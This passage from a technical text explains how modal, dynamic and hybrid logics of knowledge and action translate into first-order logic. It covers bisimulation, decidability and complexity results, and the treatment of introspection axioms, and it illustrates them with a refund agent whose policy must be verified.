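The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If "this customer is verified" is written as ∀x Verified(x), the customer is verified at every world the agent considers possible. K_a verified is then true everywhere, so no agent can break the refund rule. The prover returns a proof, which an operator has less reason to examine closely than a failure.

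### Actions

So far, *refund* has been a fact about a world. To describe what happens before and after a payment, we can treat paying as an action with its own accessibility relation. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, a handbook chapter on logics of belief, desire and intention, give the usual semantics. An arrow labelled *pay* from w to u means that the agent can pay at w and that u is a possible outcome. The formula [pay]φ, "φ is true after every possible payment", then has the same translation as a knowledge formula:

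ST_x([pay]φ) = ∀y (R_pay(x, y) → ST_y(φ))

Its counterpart ⟨pay⟩φ, "it is possible to pay and have φ true afterwards", becomes ∃y (R_pay(x, y) ∧ ST_y(φ)).

Since these arrows stand for possible payments, rewriting the refund rule with them may change its meaning. Let ⊤ be a formula that is always true. The rule ⟨pay⟩⊤ → K_a verified requires that payment be impossible unless the agent knows the customer is verified. An agent that could pay anyone but always checks first breaks this rule, though it obeys refund → K_a verified. The stricter rule suits a payment system that blocks payment until the agent knows the customer is verified. If the operator trusts the agent not to pay before then, the weaker rule is suitable. Meyer and colleagues also describe a linear version of the logic, in which all action arrows out of a world lead to the same next world. There, a *pay* arrow means that the agent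 is going to pay. The clauses of the translation stay the same, and linearity is one more first-order condition on the relations.

For a compound action, a formula built from the relations of its parts takes the place of R_pay(x, y):

- **Sequence** (α ; β, "α, then β"): ∃z (R_α(x, z) ∧ R_β(z, y))
- **Choice** (α ∪ β, "either α or β"): R_α(x, y) ∨ R_β(x, y)
- **Test** (φ?, "continue only if φ is true"): x = y ∧ ST_x(φ)

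Sequence composes the two relations, with z as the world in between. A test leaves the world unchanged, so its translation includes the equation x = y.

Consider an agent that looks up the record, checks that it knows the customer is verified, and pays. The operator wants to show that the customer is verified when the procedure ends, or [lookup ; (K_a verified)? ; pay] verified. After simplifying the equation away, the translation is:

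∀y ∀z ((R_lookup(x, y) ∧ ∀u (R_a(y, u) → Verified(u)) ∧ R_pay(y, z)) → Verified(z))

Reflexivity of R_a gives Verified(y), so the customer is verified just before the payment. But Verified(z) doesn't follow, because the translation doesn't assume that facts stay true after an action. The operator has to add a standing rule, verified → [pay] verified, and then the goal follows. A realistic specification needs many such rules, covering what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

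One can also remove compound actions before translating, since [α ; β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ, [α ∪ β]φ to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, and [ψ?]φ to ψ → φ. The result needs only two variables, whereas the direct clause for sequence needs a third. The direct clause for choice doesn't copy φ, but this method writes φ twice for each choice, so ten choices in a row produce 1,024 copies.

Schmidt and Hustadt allow further operations on actions, including negation. The action ¬α links every pair of worlds that α doesn't link. The formula [α ∪ ¬α]φ then means that φ is true at every world, so a standing rule can be part of a modal formula rather than a separate premise. Their translation still takes linear time and preserves satisfiability. They don't cover propositional dynamic logic (PDL), the standard logic of programs. PDL also lets an action repeat any number of times, which plain first-order logic can't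 define.

The clauses don't connect an agent's knowledge with its actions either. *Interaction between Knowledge, Action and Commitment within Agent Dynamic Logic* (Schmidt, Tishkovsky and Hustadt, 2004) studies axioms for such connections, including persistence of knowledge after actions and "no learning". Persistence is usually written K_a [α]φ → [α] K_a φ, which means that if the agent knows beforehand that α will make φ true, it knows φ afterwards. This is reasonable for an agent with a reliable memory. No learning is the converse, [α] K_a φ → K_a [α]φ, and it would be wrong for an identity lookup. With the verified customer at w, the agent knows after the lookup that the customer is verified, but it couldn't know beforehand that the lookup would end that way, because the person might have been an impostor.

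### KARO, a full agent logic

KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), an agent theory from the 1990s, combines many of these operators in one language. Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer designed it in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* for specifying several agents that reason about their own and each other's actions. For the refund agent, ability might mean permission to use the payment tool, and opportunity might mean that the payment service is running.

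*Reasoning about agents in the KARO framework* (Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues, 2001) proposes two methods for automating reasoning in a core of the KARO agent theory, comprising dynamic logic, a logic of knowledge, a logic of wishes and some non-standard operators. One method translates the core into first-order logic and applies resolution. The other embeds it in a combination of S5 and CTL, a temporal logic of branching futures, and uses a resolution calculus made for that combination. Both methods have shortcomings, and neither covers all of KARO. *Verification within the KARO Agent Theory* (Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues, 2006) again treats only the core and suggests ways to extend both methods.

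The components listed for the core do not include commitments. In the fuller theory, making or dropping a commitment is an action that changes the model, whereas the clauses above only describe moves between worlds of a fixed model. Unbounded repetition is also a problem, so a clause-by-clause translation into first-order logic has to omit it or limit the number of repetitions.

A richer target logic can cover more of the theory. In *Deciding Agent Logics*, Hirsch (2001) proved KARO decidable by translating it into SnS, a logic of infinite trees that can quantify over sets of nodes. SnS is too complex for practical automated reasoning, so Hirsch extended the translation to WSnS, a variant in which those sets must be finite and for which tools exist.

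### What modal formulas cannot tell apart

Every modal formula of the kind considered here has a first-order translation, but many first-order formulas are not equivalent to the translation of any modal formula. The simplest example is R_a(x, x), which means that world x has an arrow to itself.

One model has a single world s, where *verified* is true and the only arrow leads from s back to s. Unrolling the loop gives a second model, an endless chain of worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, with *verified* true at each and an arrow from each world to the next. The formula R_a(x, x) is true at s and false at every world of the chain. But every modal formula has the same truth value at s and at 0, because in both models *verified* is true at every world and every world has an arrow starting from it.

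The exact notion behind this is bisimulation. Perkov (2019), in *Tableau-based translation from first-order logic to modal logic*, defines a bisimulation as a non-empty relation that pairs worlds of one model with worlds of another under three conditions:

- **Atoms:** paired worlds agree on every atomic statement.
- **Forth:** if w is paired with w′ and an arrow leads from w to v, then an arrow leads from w′ to some v′ paired with v.
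- **Back:** the same holds with the two models exchanged.

With several agents and actions, the last two conditions apply to each relation separately. In the example, we pair s with every number n, and the paired states satisfy the same atoms. The loop at s matches the step from n to n + 1 because s is also paired with n + 1, so the forth and back conditions both hold.

Paired worlds satisfy the same modal formulas, again by induction. Suppose w is paired with w′ and K_a φ is true at w. For any arrow from w′ to v′, the back condition gives an arrow from w to some v paired with v′. Since K_a φ is true at w, φ is true at v, and by the induction assumption it is also true at v′. So K_a φ is true at w′. The other direction follows in the same way from the forth condition.

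The chain has to be endless. If it stopped after ten steps, its last world would have no arrows, so the agent there would "know" even a contradiction. A formula with eleven nested operators could distinguish this chain from the endless one at world 0, using ten operators to reach the last world and one more to express that no arrow leaves it. The truth of a modal formula depends only on worlds within as many steps as it has nested operators, so a formula with only ten would have the same truth value at world 0 in both chains, which are the same for the first ten steps.

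Johan van Benthem proved that a first-order formula F(x) in this vocabulary is equivalent to the translation of a modal formula if and only if it has the same truth value at any two worlds that a bisimulation pairs. The induction above proves the "only if" direction. For the other direction, suppose F has the same truth value at any two such worlds, and collect all the modal formulas that follow from F. If together they imply F, then finitely many of them do, by the compactness of first-order logic, and the conjunction of those is a modal formula equivalent to F. To show that they do imply F, take any world w where they are all true. Compactness also provides a world v where F is true and which satisfies the same modal formulas as w. We can enlarge both models, without changing the truth of any first-order formula at w or v, until a bisimulation pairs the two worlds. Since F is true at v,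 it is also true at w.

No algorithm can always decide whether a first-order formula falls within this boundary. Perkov's partial procedure tries to build two models and a bisimulation between them that does not preserve the formula's truth value. If every attempt ends in contradiction, the formula has a modal equivalent, and the procedure extracts one. If there is no modal equivalent, it may run forever. The procedure could help an operator whose engineer has written a requirement directly in first-order logic. For instance, ∃y (R_a(x, y) ∧ Refund(x) ∧ ¬Verified(y)) is not literally a translation, because Refund(x) sits inside the quantifier over y. Moving it outside gives the translation of refund ∧ ¬K_a verified, which an operator can recognise as a violation of the rule.

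The boundary is partly an advantage for specification. A model checker can merge states that a bisimulation pairs without changing the result for any modal requirement, and in the example this reduces an infinite system to a single state. The boundary also explains why reflexivity is stated as a first-order premise. The formula K_a verified → verified is true at every world in the chain, although no world there has an arrow to itself, so adding the formula to the policy doesn't guarantee those arrows. Axiom T corresponds to reflexivity only because it must hold for every statement φ and every choice of which atoms are true at which worlds.

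The boundary also excludes some requirements an operator might want. No modal formula expresses that a payment has exactly one possible outcome, because a model with two identical outcomes is bisimilar to a model with one. A modal formula also can't express that cancelling a refund returns the system to the same state as before, rather than to a different state where the same modal formulas are true. Often the operator only needs the balance and the customer's status to be as they were, which a modal formula can express. If the operator needs the system to return to the same state, the language must have names for individual worlds, which hybrid logic adds.

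## Translating requirements that name particular states

Suppose the operator wants every action open to the refund agent to be reversible: whatever the agent does next, some further action must be able to bring the system back to this very state. Ordinary modal formulas can't require a return to the same state, but hybrid logic can:

↓x.□◇x

Here □φ means that φ is true after every available action, and ◇φ means that φ is true after at least one. Both use a relation R that links each state to the states a single action can lead to. The operator ↓x gives the current state the name x, and x is then a formula that is true at that state and nowhere else. If z is the current state, the first-order translation simplifies to

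∀y (R(z, y) → R(y, z))

The one-world loop at the end of the previous section satisfies this, because its only arrow leads from s back to s. The endless chain doesn't, because an arrow leads from 0 to 1 and none leads back. A bisimulation pairs s with 0, so no ordinary modal formula is equivalent to ↓x.□◇x.

Before adopting this rule, the operator should check what counts as a state. If the state includes a log of the agent's calls, each action adds an entry that no later action can remove, so the rule is false wherever the agent can act. The operator probably wants to leave the log out of the state, and may also want a weaker rule. The formula ↓x.[pay]⟨cancel⟩x requires only that cancelling can undo a payment, and it translates to ∀y (R_pay(z, y) → R_cancel(y, z)).

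### Nominals, @ and ↓

Areces and ten Cate, in *Hybrid Logics*, trace the field to Arthur Prior, who worked on the logic of time in the 1950s. Three additions to modal logic matter here, and each adds one clause to the standard translation:

- ST_x(i) = (x = i). A nominal i is an atomic statement that is true at exactly one world. On the right, i is a first-order constant for that world.
- ST_x(@_i φ) = ST_i(φ). The formula @_i φ, "at i, φ", is true at any world if φ is true at the world that i names.
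- ST_x(↓z.φ) = ∃z (z = x ∧ ST_x(φ)). The formula ↓z.φ is true at a world if φ is true there once z names that world.

The first two clauses treat names introduced by ↓ in the same way as nominals. The proof that the translation preserves truth is by induction, with a short case for each clause. For @, the formula @_i φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at the world named i, and ST_i(φ) expresses this condition by the induction assumption.

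The reversibility rule first becomes ∃x (x = z ∧ ∀y (R(z, y) → ∃u (R(y, u) ∧ u = x))). Since u equals x and x equals z, we can replace both with z, which gives the short formula above.

When we translate ↓z.φ, z needs its own variable because it refers back to a state whose variable may since have been reused. The formulas of the previous section never refer back in this way. In *On the complexity of hybrid logics with binders*, ten Cate and Franceschet (2005) point out that an earlier definition wrongly replaced z with the current variable. For example, ↓z.◇◇z means "two steps can lead back here". If we reuse variables as in the previous section, ◇◇z becomes ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ ∃x (R(y, x) ∧ x = z)). Replacing z with x turns the last part into x = x, so the formula means only that two steps are possible.

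With @, a formula can return to a state it has named. The previous section noted that no modal formula expresses that a payment has exactly one possible outcome, but this one does:

↓x.⟨pay⟩↓y.@_x[pay]y

The formula names the current state x, moves to an outcome of the payment and names it y, then returns to x and requires every outcome to be y. Areces and ten Cate define the temporal operator "until" in a similar way. If R instead leads from each state to all later ones, "ψ until φ" is ↓x.◇↓y.(φ ∧ @_x□(◇y → ψ)), which means that φ is true at some later state y and ψ is true at every state between x and y.

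Nominals can also express frame conditions that modal formulas without nominals can't. Requiring i → ¬◇i for every choice of i rules out arrows from a world to itself. *Algorithmic Correspondence for Hybrid Logic with Binder* (Zhao, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes the first-order condition for a broad class of such formulas.

### Naming the state in which approval was given

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund at one state of a run, and the agent pays later. The operator wants the agent to have known, when the supervisor approved, that the customer was verified. If i names the approval state, the requirement and its translation are:

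- refund → @_i K_a verified
- Refund(x) → ∀y (R_a(i, y) → Verified(y))

The order of @_i and K_a matters. The right side of refund → K_a @_i verified translates to ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Verified(i)), and y doesn't occur in Verified(i). So as long as the agent considers at least one world possible, the formula is equivalent to refund → @_i verified. An agent that has never looked at the customer's record complies if the customer was verified at i. This is because i names the same world wherever we evaluate it, so @_i verified has the same truth value at every world and the agent can't be uncertain about it.

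A nominal names only one state, so it doesn't help with a run containing many approvals. For that we need ↓, which can name each approval as it happens. With G for "now and at every later state", the rule becomes:

G(approve → ↓x.G(refund → @_x K_a verified))

This is strict if a customer's case has several approvals, because the agent can pay only if it knew at every approval that the customer was verified.

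### Taking another agent's perspective

Names can stand for people as well as states. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (Braüner, 2013) uses names for people to analyse the Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology. A child watches Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Most children over four say she will look in the basket, while younger children say the box, where they know the marble is.

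Braüner evaluates formulas at persons, and the nominal a names Sally. S, D and B mean that the person sees, deduces or believes something. Let p(t) be "the marble is in the basket at time t", with t₀ before Sally leaves and t₁ after she returns. In this analysis, people believe what they see and what they deduce. The principle of inertia is that someone who believes p at one time, and has no contrary belief at a later time, deduces that p is still true.

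The child starts from @_a S p(t₀), since Sally saw the marble in the basket, and from @_a ¬B¬p(t₁), since she was away when Anne moved it. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The child takes Sally's perspective by assuming a.
2. At a, the first premise gives S p(t₀), so B p(t₀) is true.
3. The second premise gives ¬B¬p(t₁). By inertia D p(t₁) is true, and therefore so is B p(t₁).
4. The child leaves Sally's perspective with the conclusion @_a B p(t₁): Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

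The rule for changing perspective lets the child carry over only statements whose truth doesn't depend on perspective, such as those starting with @_a or comparing two times. An unlabelled B¬p(t₁) means "I believe the marble is not in the basket", so the child can't carry it over to Sally. The derivation doesn't use the marble's real location, so it describes how to get the right answer but doesn't explain why younger children get it wrong.

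The refund agent may have to reason like this about a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer sees at nine o'clock that a customer is verified, and the verification lapses at noon. An agent that knows about the lapse should still conclude that the reviewer believes the customer is verified, and should perhaps send a warning. This conclusion depends on a weak premise, that the reviewer has no belief to the contrary. The designer has to supply that premise, and it is false if the system automatically alerts reviewers of lapses.

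Braüner's belief operator B has no accessibility relation, so Sally needn't believe every consequence of her beliefs, and the clause for K_a doesn't apply. In first-order logic, we can instead use one predicate, Believes(x, t), for "person x believes p(t)" and another for "person x believes not-p(t)". The conclusion becomes Believes(sally, t₁).

### Translating back from first-order logic

With one more operator, we can also translate every first-order formula about worlds into hybrid logic. Let Eφ mean that φ is true at some world, whether or not any arrow leads there. Areces and ten Cate's translation HT leaves "not", "and" and the other connectives in place and has these clauses, where s and t are constants or variables:

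- HT(P(s)) = @_s p
- HT(R(s, t)) = @_s◇t
- HT(s = t) = @_s t
- HT(∃x φ) = E↓x.HT(φ)

If the formula has a free variable x for the current world, we put ↓x in front of the result. The engineer's formula from the previous section, ∃y (R_a(x, y) ∧ Refund(x) ∧ ¬Verified(y)), becomes

↓x.E↓y.(@_x◇_a y ∧ @_x refund ∧ ¬@_y verified)

where ◇_a means "agent a considers possible". This is harder to read than refund ∧ ¬K_a verified, but unlike Perkov's procedure, the translation always finishes.

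The hybrid language with E and ↓ therefore has the same expressive power as first-order logic. It doesn't need @, because @_i φ is equivalent to E(i ∧ φ). With @ and ↓ but no E, the language matches only the bounded fragment, in which every quantifier has the form ∃x (R(s, x) ∧ …) or ∀x (R(s, x) → …). Formulas in this fragment can't describe worlds that no path of arrows reaches from the current world or a named one. Policies rarely need to describe such worlds, but a standing rule about every world then has to be a separate premise. *A Modular Bisimulation Characterisation for Fragments of Hybrid Logic* (Badia, Găină and colleagues, 2023) defines a matching notion of bisimulation for each standard combination of these operators, including ↓ with nominals, a case earlier work had left open.

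### The price of each operator

The language with both E and ↓ can express all of first-order logic, so no procedure can decide satisfiability for it. The table shows how hard satisfiability is for weaker languages. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. NP and NEXPTIME allow polynomial and exponential time, respectively, for a program that may guess.

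| Language | Satisfiability | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Modal logic with nominals and @ | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| The same with ↓ | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| With ↓, but never between two universal operators | in 2EXPTIME | at least NP-hard |
| With ↓, at most k successors per world (k ≥ 2) | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| With ↓, at most one successor per world | NP-complete | polynomial time |

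Adding nominals and @ to modal logic makes satisfiability almost no harder to check. The problem is PSPACE-complete for modal logic without names, and *A Road-map on Complexity for Hybrid Logics* (Areces, Blackburn and Marx, 1999) showed that it remains so when they are added. A procedure can first guess which parts of the formula are true at each named world, then explore the unnamed worlds one branch at a time, to a depth limited by the nesting of operators.

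Frame conditions can change the complexity of reasoning with nominals. According to Areces and ten Cate, a single nominal raises it from PSPACE to EXPTIME when every arrow must run in both directions, and also when the language has operators for both past and future. With past and future operators over linear time, the problem is only NP-complete.

Adding ↓ makes satisfiability undecidable even without E. The proof by ten Cate and Franceschet adds one world, s, with an arrow to every other world. It translates "there is an x such that φ" as @_s◇↓x.φ, so that moving from s to a successor chooses the world that x names. A procedure that decided satisfiability for this language would also decide it for first-order formulas with one relation, which is impossible. Hoffmann (2015), in *Undecidability of a Very Simple Modal Logic with Binding*, notes that the problem remains undecidable with one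 relation and no atomic statements except nominals.

Limiting where ↓ occurs can make satisfiability decidable. The harmful pattern, which ten Cate and Franceschet call □↓□, is a universal operator (such as □, K_a or G) containing a ↓ that contains another universal operator. To look for the pattern, we first move all negations inwards until they apply only to atoms. If no universal operator contains a given ↓, the formula names only one state there, so a new nominal can replace the ↓. If the ↓ contains no universal operator, the translation is in a guarded fragment where satisfiability is decidable. Together, these two arguments cover every formula without the pattern.

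The formula ↓x.□◇x is safe, because it is satisfiable exactly when i ∧ □◇i is. As a standing rule it becomes A↓x.□◇x, where A means "at every world", and this version contains the pattern. But its translation, ∀z ∀y (R(z, y) → R(y, z)), is the condition that R is symmetric, and it uses only two variables. If the rest of the policy is in ordinary modal logic, the whole policy stays in the decidable two-variable fragment. A formula with the pattern can therefore be safe, so simplifying the translation is worth trying before giving up on the formula.

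The rule about repeated approvals also contains the pattern, so there is no guarantee when it is a premise. When it is the goal, we test its negation, which is true if the supervisor approves at some state, the agent pays later, and the agent considers it possible at the approval state that the customer is unverified. Negation turns every universal operator into an existential one, so a new nominal can replace ↓. Checking whether the rule follows from a policy may therefore be easier than checking what follows from the rule.

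*A Proof Procedure for Hybrid Logic with Binders, Transitivity and Relation Hierarchies* (2013) extends the decision procedure for pattern-free formulas to several relations, including transitive ones such as "later". Decidability fails again if the language also allows relations to be declared functional, meaning that each world has at most one successor.

Other restrictions apply to the models. *Complexity of Hybrid Logics over Transitive Frames* (2008) proves that satisfiability with ↓ but without @ is NEXPTIME-complete over transitive frames. *The Complexity of Monotone Hybrid Logics over Linear Frames* (2012) lists equivalence relations as another decidable case, which would suit a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5. If each world has at most k successors, a formula with d nested operators can describe only the finitely many worlds within d steps of the current world or a named one,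 so a program can search all possible models. For the refund agent, this means limiting the number of results a tool call can have and the number of worlds the agent considers possible.

Removing negation also makes satisfiability easier to decide, but it excludes too much. *Modal Fragments* (2026) reports that satisfiability for negation-free formulas with ↓ is PSPACE-complete over states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The refund rule isn't negation-free, because refund → K_a verified is an abbreviation for ¬refund ∨ K_a verified.

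The number of names in use at once matters more for model checking than the position of ↓. Ten Cate and Franceschet show that checking a fixed formula on a structure with n worlds takes time at most proportional to n^(w+2) if no part of the formula has more than w free names. The reversibility rule has w = 1, so the bound is n³.

### Several kinds of state, and systems within systems

A description of the refund system may need separate states for the conversation, the customer database and the payment service. Leuştean, Moangă and Serbanuta (2020), in *Many-Sorted Hybrid Modal Languages*, assign each world a sort and let one operator combine formulas of different sorts. For instance, config(φ, ψ) describes a machine whose stack satisfies φ and whose memory satisfies ψ. The accessibility relation then has a place for the whole and one for each part:

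ST_x(config(φ, ψ)) = ∃y ∃z (R_config(x, y, z) ∧ ST_y(φ) ∧ ST_z(ψ))

The operator @ also lets a formula of one sort state a fact about another sort. Leuştean and colleagues use it to prove that after a short program runs, a variable has the value 1 in a named memory state. Similarly, a formula about the refund conversation could contain @_d verified, where d names a state of the customer database. Leuştean and colleagues hope that reasoning will require less computation with @ than with quantifiers, but they leave decidability open.

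Sometimes one state contains a whole system of its own. In Madeira, Martins and Barbosa (2016), in *A logic for n-dimensional hierarchical refinement*, the example is a strongbox that can be closed, open or checking access. The closed state contains two inner states, *idle* and *blocked*, and only from *idle* can the strongbox go on to ask for identification. In the translation, a position in a two-layer system needs two variables, x₀ for the outer state and x₁ for the inner one. A predicate D₁(x₀, x₁) records which combinations exist, and the inner relation R₁ links only those:

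- ST(◇₁φ) at (x₀, x₁) is ∃y₀ ∃y₁ (R₁(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁) ∧ ST(φ) at (y₀, y₁)).
- ST(@_i φ) at (x₀, x₁), for an inner state i, is D₁(x₀, i) ∧ ST(φ) at (x₀, i).

The D₁ in the second clause makes @ behave differently than in ordinary hybrid logic, where exactly one of @_blocked φ and @_blocked ¬φ would be true. When the strongbox is open, it has no inner state *blocked*, so both are false.

The layers can also be inconsistent. Madeira and colleagues call a model hierarchical if an outer transition exists exactly when some inner transition realises it. Without this condition, the outer diagram might have no arrow from "rejected" to "paid" even though an inner transition leads from one to the other. An operator who checks only the outer diagram would wrongly conclude that the agent can't pay a rejected claim.

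Răzvan Diaconescu and Alexandre Madeira generalise the construction in *Encoding Hybridized Institutions into First-Order Logic*. They start from any logic that fits a general definition and build a hybrid logic in which each world contains a complete model of the original logic. If the original logic has an encoding in first-order logic, they extend that encoding to the hybrid version. For example, if each world contains the balances of all accounts, balance(c) becomes balance(x, c), where x is the world. They also give conditions under which a property follows in the hybrid logic exactly when its encoding follows in first-order logic, so that a first-order prover's answer applies to the original requirement.

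## Adding introspection without losing decidability

Suppose the operator makes the earlier escalation rule, ¬K_a verified → escalate, a standing rule for the refund agent. The operator wants to show that whenever the agent doesn't know the customer is verified, it knows that the case must be escalated: ¬K_a verified → K_a escalate. This doesn't follow from the standard translation alone. In one countermodel, x has arrows to y and z, and z's only arrow leads back to itself. The customer is unverified at y and verified at z, so K_a verified is false at x and true at z. If *escalate* is true at x and y and false at z, the rule holds everywhere, but K_a escalate is false at x because x has an arrow to z.

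The missing assumption is axiom 5, which says that if the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Its frame condition requires an arrow from z to y, which makes `K_a verified` false at z and removes the countermodel. But with that condition added, the problem is no longer in the fragment of first-order logic where a prover is guaranteed to finish.

### What each axiom requires of the arrows

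| Axiom | Condition on R | In first-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| T: K_a φ → φ | reflexive | ∀x R(x, x) |
| D: B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | serial | ∀x ∃y R(x, y) |
| 4: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | transitive | ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z)) → R(x, z)) |
| 5: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | Euclidean | ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z)) → R(y, z)) |

KD45, the usual logic of belief, therefore requires serial, transitive and Euclidean arrows. Dropping D gives K45, which allows an agent to have contradictory beliefs. S5 requires the arrows to be reflexive and Euclidean, which makes R an equivalence relation.

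We can compute these conditions from the axioms. For axiom 4, we take any world x and make p true only at the worlds x has an arrow to, which is the least that makes K_a p true at x. Then K_a K_a p is true at x only if every world two steps from x is also one step from x, so R must be transitive. Making p true at more worlds can't make K_a K_a p false, so no other choice of where p is true adds a requirement. Axiom 5 is equivalent to saying that if the agent considers p possible, it knows that it does. We make p true at only one world y that x has an arrow to. Every world z that x has an arrow to must then have an arrow to y, so R must be Euclidean.

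Henrik Sahlqvist proved in 1975 that this method works for a class of axioms recognisable by their form. The simplest are implications. The right side must be positive, meaning that each atom is under an even number of negations. The left side combines atoms, each preceded by any number of K operators, using "and", "or" and "considers possible". By Sahlqvist's theorem, an algorithm can compute a first-order frame condition for each axiom in the class, and every formula valid under a set of these conditions is provable from the corresponding axioms. So replacing axioms 4 and 5 with their frame conditions doesn't change what follows from them. Some axioms outside the class have no first-order condition.

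The theorem doesn't guarantee decidability. If the operator's goal follows, a complete prover will find a proof given enough time and memory, but if it doesn't, the prover may run forever.

### Why transitivity and the Euclidean condition are not guarded

In the guarded fragment, every quantifier has the form ∀y (G → φ) or ∃y (G ∧ φ), where the guard G is an atom containing all the free variables of φ. The standard translation has this form, as in ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Verified(y)), where the guard is R_a(x, y). Since the translation also needs only two variables, it lies in GF2, the two-variable guarded fragment, where satisfiability is decidable in exponential time (EXPTIME). The conditions for T and D are also in GF2, because the equation x = x can guard a quantifier over a single world.

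Transitivity has three variables, and an atom built from R contains at most two, so no such atom can guard all three. The loosely guarded fragment allows a conjunction of atoms as a guard, but each quantified variable must appear together with every other variable in some atom of the guard. In the transitivity condition, x and z appear together only in the conclusion, R(x, z), and in the Euclidean condition the same is true of y and z. As Feng and colleagues point out, both conditions therefore fall outside the loosely guarded fragment too.

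Rewriting the conditions doesn't help, because no guarded formula about R can express transitivity or the Euclidean condition. Two models show why. The first has two worlds and all four possible arrows. The second has three worlds in a row, each with arrows to itself and its immediate neighbours. The first model is transitive and Euclidean. The second is neither, because arrows join the middle world to both ends but don't join the ends to each other. A guarded formula can only compare worlds that an arrow joins, and in both models every world has an arrow to itself and arrows to and from at least one neighbour. Every guarded formula about R therefore has the same truth value in both models.

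Demri and de Nivelle recall in *Deciding regular grammar logics with converse through first-order logic* that adding transitivity to guarded formulas as an extra premise makes satisfiability undecidable in general. The problem is decidable again if the formulas have two variables and binary relations occur only in guards, but it is then complete for doubly exponential time. This is much harder than the original modal problem, since satisfiability in K45, KD45 and S5 with two or more agents is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty therefore comes from how we encode introspection rather than from introspection itself.

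### Replacing the frame conditions

One solution is to replace the accessibility relation with functions. Ohlbach's *Semantics Based Translation Methods for Modal Logics* calls this the functional translation, as opposed to the relational translation used so far. If the agent always considers some world possible (seriality), each function f can map every world to one accessible from it. K_a verified then becomes ∀f Verified(f(x)), and a path of several arrows becomes a composition of functions. Reflexivity means that the identity is one of the functions, and transitivity means that composing two functions always leads to an accessible world. These frame conditions become equations, which the prover must take into account whenever it compares two terms. Without seriality, a function may be undefined at some worlds, and the translation needs an extra predicate to record where.

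An optimised version moves "there is a function" in front of "for every function" where possible, which simplifies the terms. In *Resolution is a Decision Procedure for Many Propositional Modal Logics*, Schmidt (1997) proved that ordinary resolution, with a step that removes redundant parts of clauses, decides the resulting formulas for several logics. She names K, KD, KT and KB (which has symmetric arrows), their combinations and their multi-agent versions. None of these includes axiom 4 or 5, so the result doesn't cover introspection.

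Ohlbach also describes the semi-functional translation, which uses functions only for "considers possible". Andreas Nonnengart developed a version in 1993. Wilk (2024) reports in *Translation-Based Theorem Proving for First-Order Modal Logic* that it considerably shortens the frame conditions in serial logics. Seriality becomes R(x, f(x)), and transitivity becomes R(x, y) → R(x, f(y)).

For a single KD45 agent, all the conditions reduce to R(x, f(y)), because in the part of the model reachable from the starting world, any world that is accessible from one world is accessible from all of them. This is similar to Schmidt and Hustadt's reduction for a single S5 agent, described earlier. With two agents, a and b, the KD45 reduction fails because b's arrows can lead to worlds where a has different information, so the operator has to state a's conditions as rules again. GF2 has no function symbols,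 so its decidability guarantee doesn't apply to this translation, which uses f.

The other remedies keep the relation and add only the consequences of introspection that the formula needs. In Schmidt and Hustadt (2007), in *The axiomatic translation principle for modal logic*, the axiomatic translation applies the modal axioms to the statements that occur in the problem. For example, let Q(x) mean that K_a verified is true at x. Instead of transitivity, we add

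∀x (Q(x) → ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Q(y)))

This is axiom 4 for the statement *verified* alone, and it is guarded. A longer formula needs such a premise for each of its K_a subformulas. The added premises are true in every transitive model, so they can't produce a wrong proof. Completeness is harder to prove, because one must show for each logic that finitely many instances of an axiom can replace the full axiom, which holds for every statement. Schmidt and Hustadt prove this for a number of logics, including some with transitive or Euclidean arrows, and report encouraging experiments with first-order provers.

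### Frame conditions as paths

Demri and de Nivelle's method gives a general account of which instances are needed. It treats a step along one of agent a's arrows as a letter, a, and a step backwards along such an arrow as another letter, ā. A frame condition becomes a rule for rewriting letters:

- **Reflexivity:** a → ε, where ε is the empty path. Staying in place counts as following an arrow.
- **Transitivity:** a → aa. Two steps forward count as one arrow.
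- **Euclidean condition:** a → āa. A step back and then a step forward count as one arrow.

Starting from a and applying the rules repeatedly produces all the paths that the frame conditions turn into arrows. K_a ψ is true at a world only if ψ is true at the end of every such path. The method works if a finite automaton (a machine that reads one letter at a time and has finitely many states) can recognise these paths. The translation introduces a predicate for each state of the automaton and uses guarded formulas to describe how the state changes along an arrow.

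For K45, the paths are exactly those that end with a step forward. A simplified version of the construction needs only one new predicate, M, for "marked". To say that K_a verified is true at c, we write M(c) and add two premises:

- ∀x ∀y (R_a(x, y) → (M(x) ↔ M(y)))
- ∀x ∀y (R_a(x, y) → (M(x) → Verified(y)))

The mark spreads along arrows in both directions, and every arrow from a marked world leads to a world where the customer is verified. Each formula has two variables and the guard R_a(x, y). We must first move negations inwards until they apply only to atoms. "Considers possible" then keeps its usual translation, and each distinct K_a subformula has its own mark.

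This is enough to prove the goal about escalation. Suppose that at x the agent doesn't know the customer is verified and doesn't know that the case must be escalated. Then arrows lead from x to some y where the customer is unverified and to some z where the agent doesn't escalate. The standing rule at z is M(z) ∨ Escalate(z), so z is marked. Then x is marked too, so Verified(y) must be true, which contradicts the choice of y.

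The output's size is at most proportional to the formula's length times the size of the largest automaton, so for any fixed logic it is linear in the formula's length. The output is in GF2, which gives an EXPTIME bound. Demri and de Nivelle list K4, S4, K5, K45 and S5 among the logics covered. Rules can also connect relations. For example, if k and b are an agent's knowledge and belief relations, the rule k → b means that the agent believes whatever it knows.

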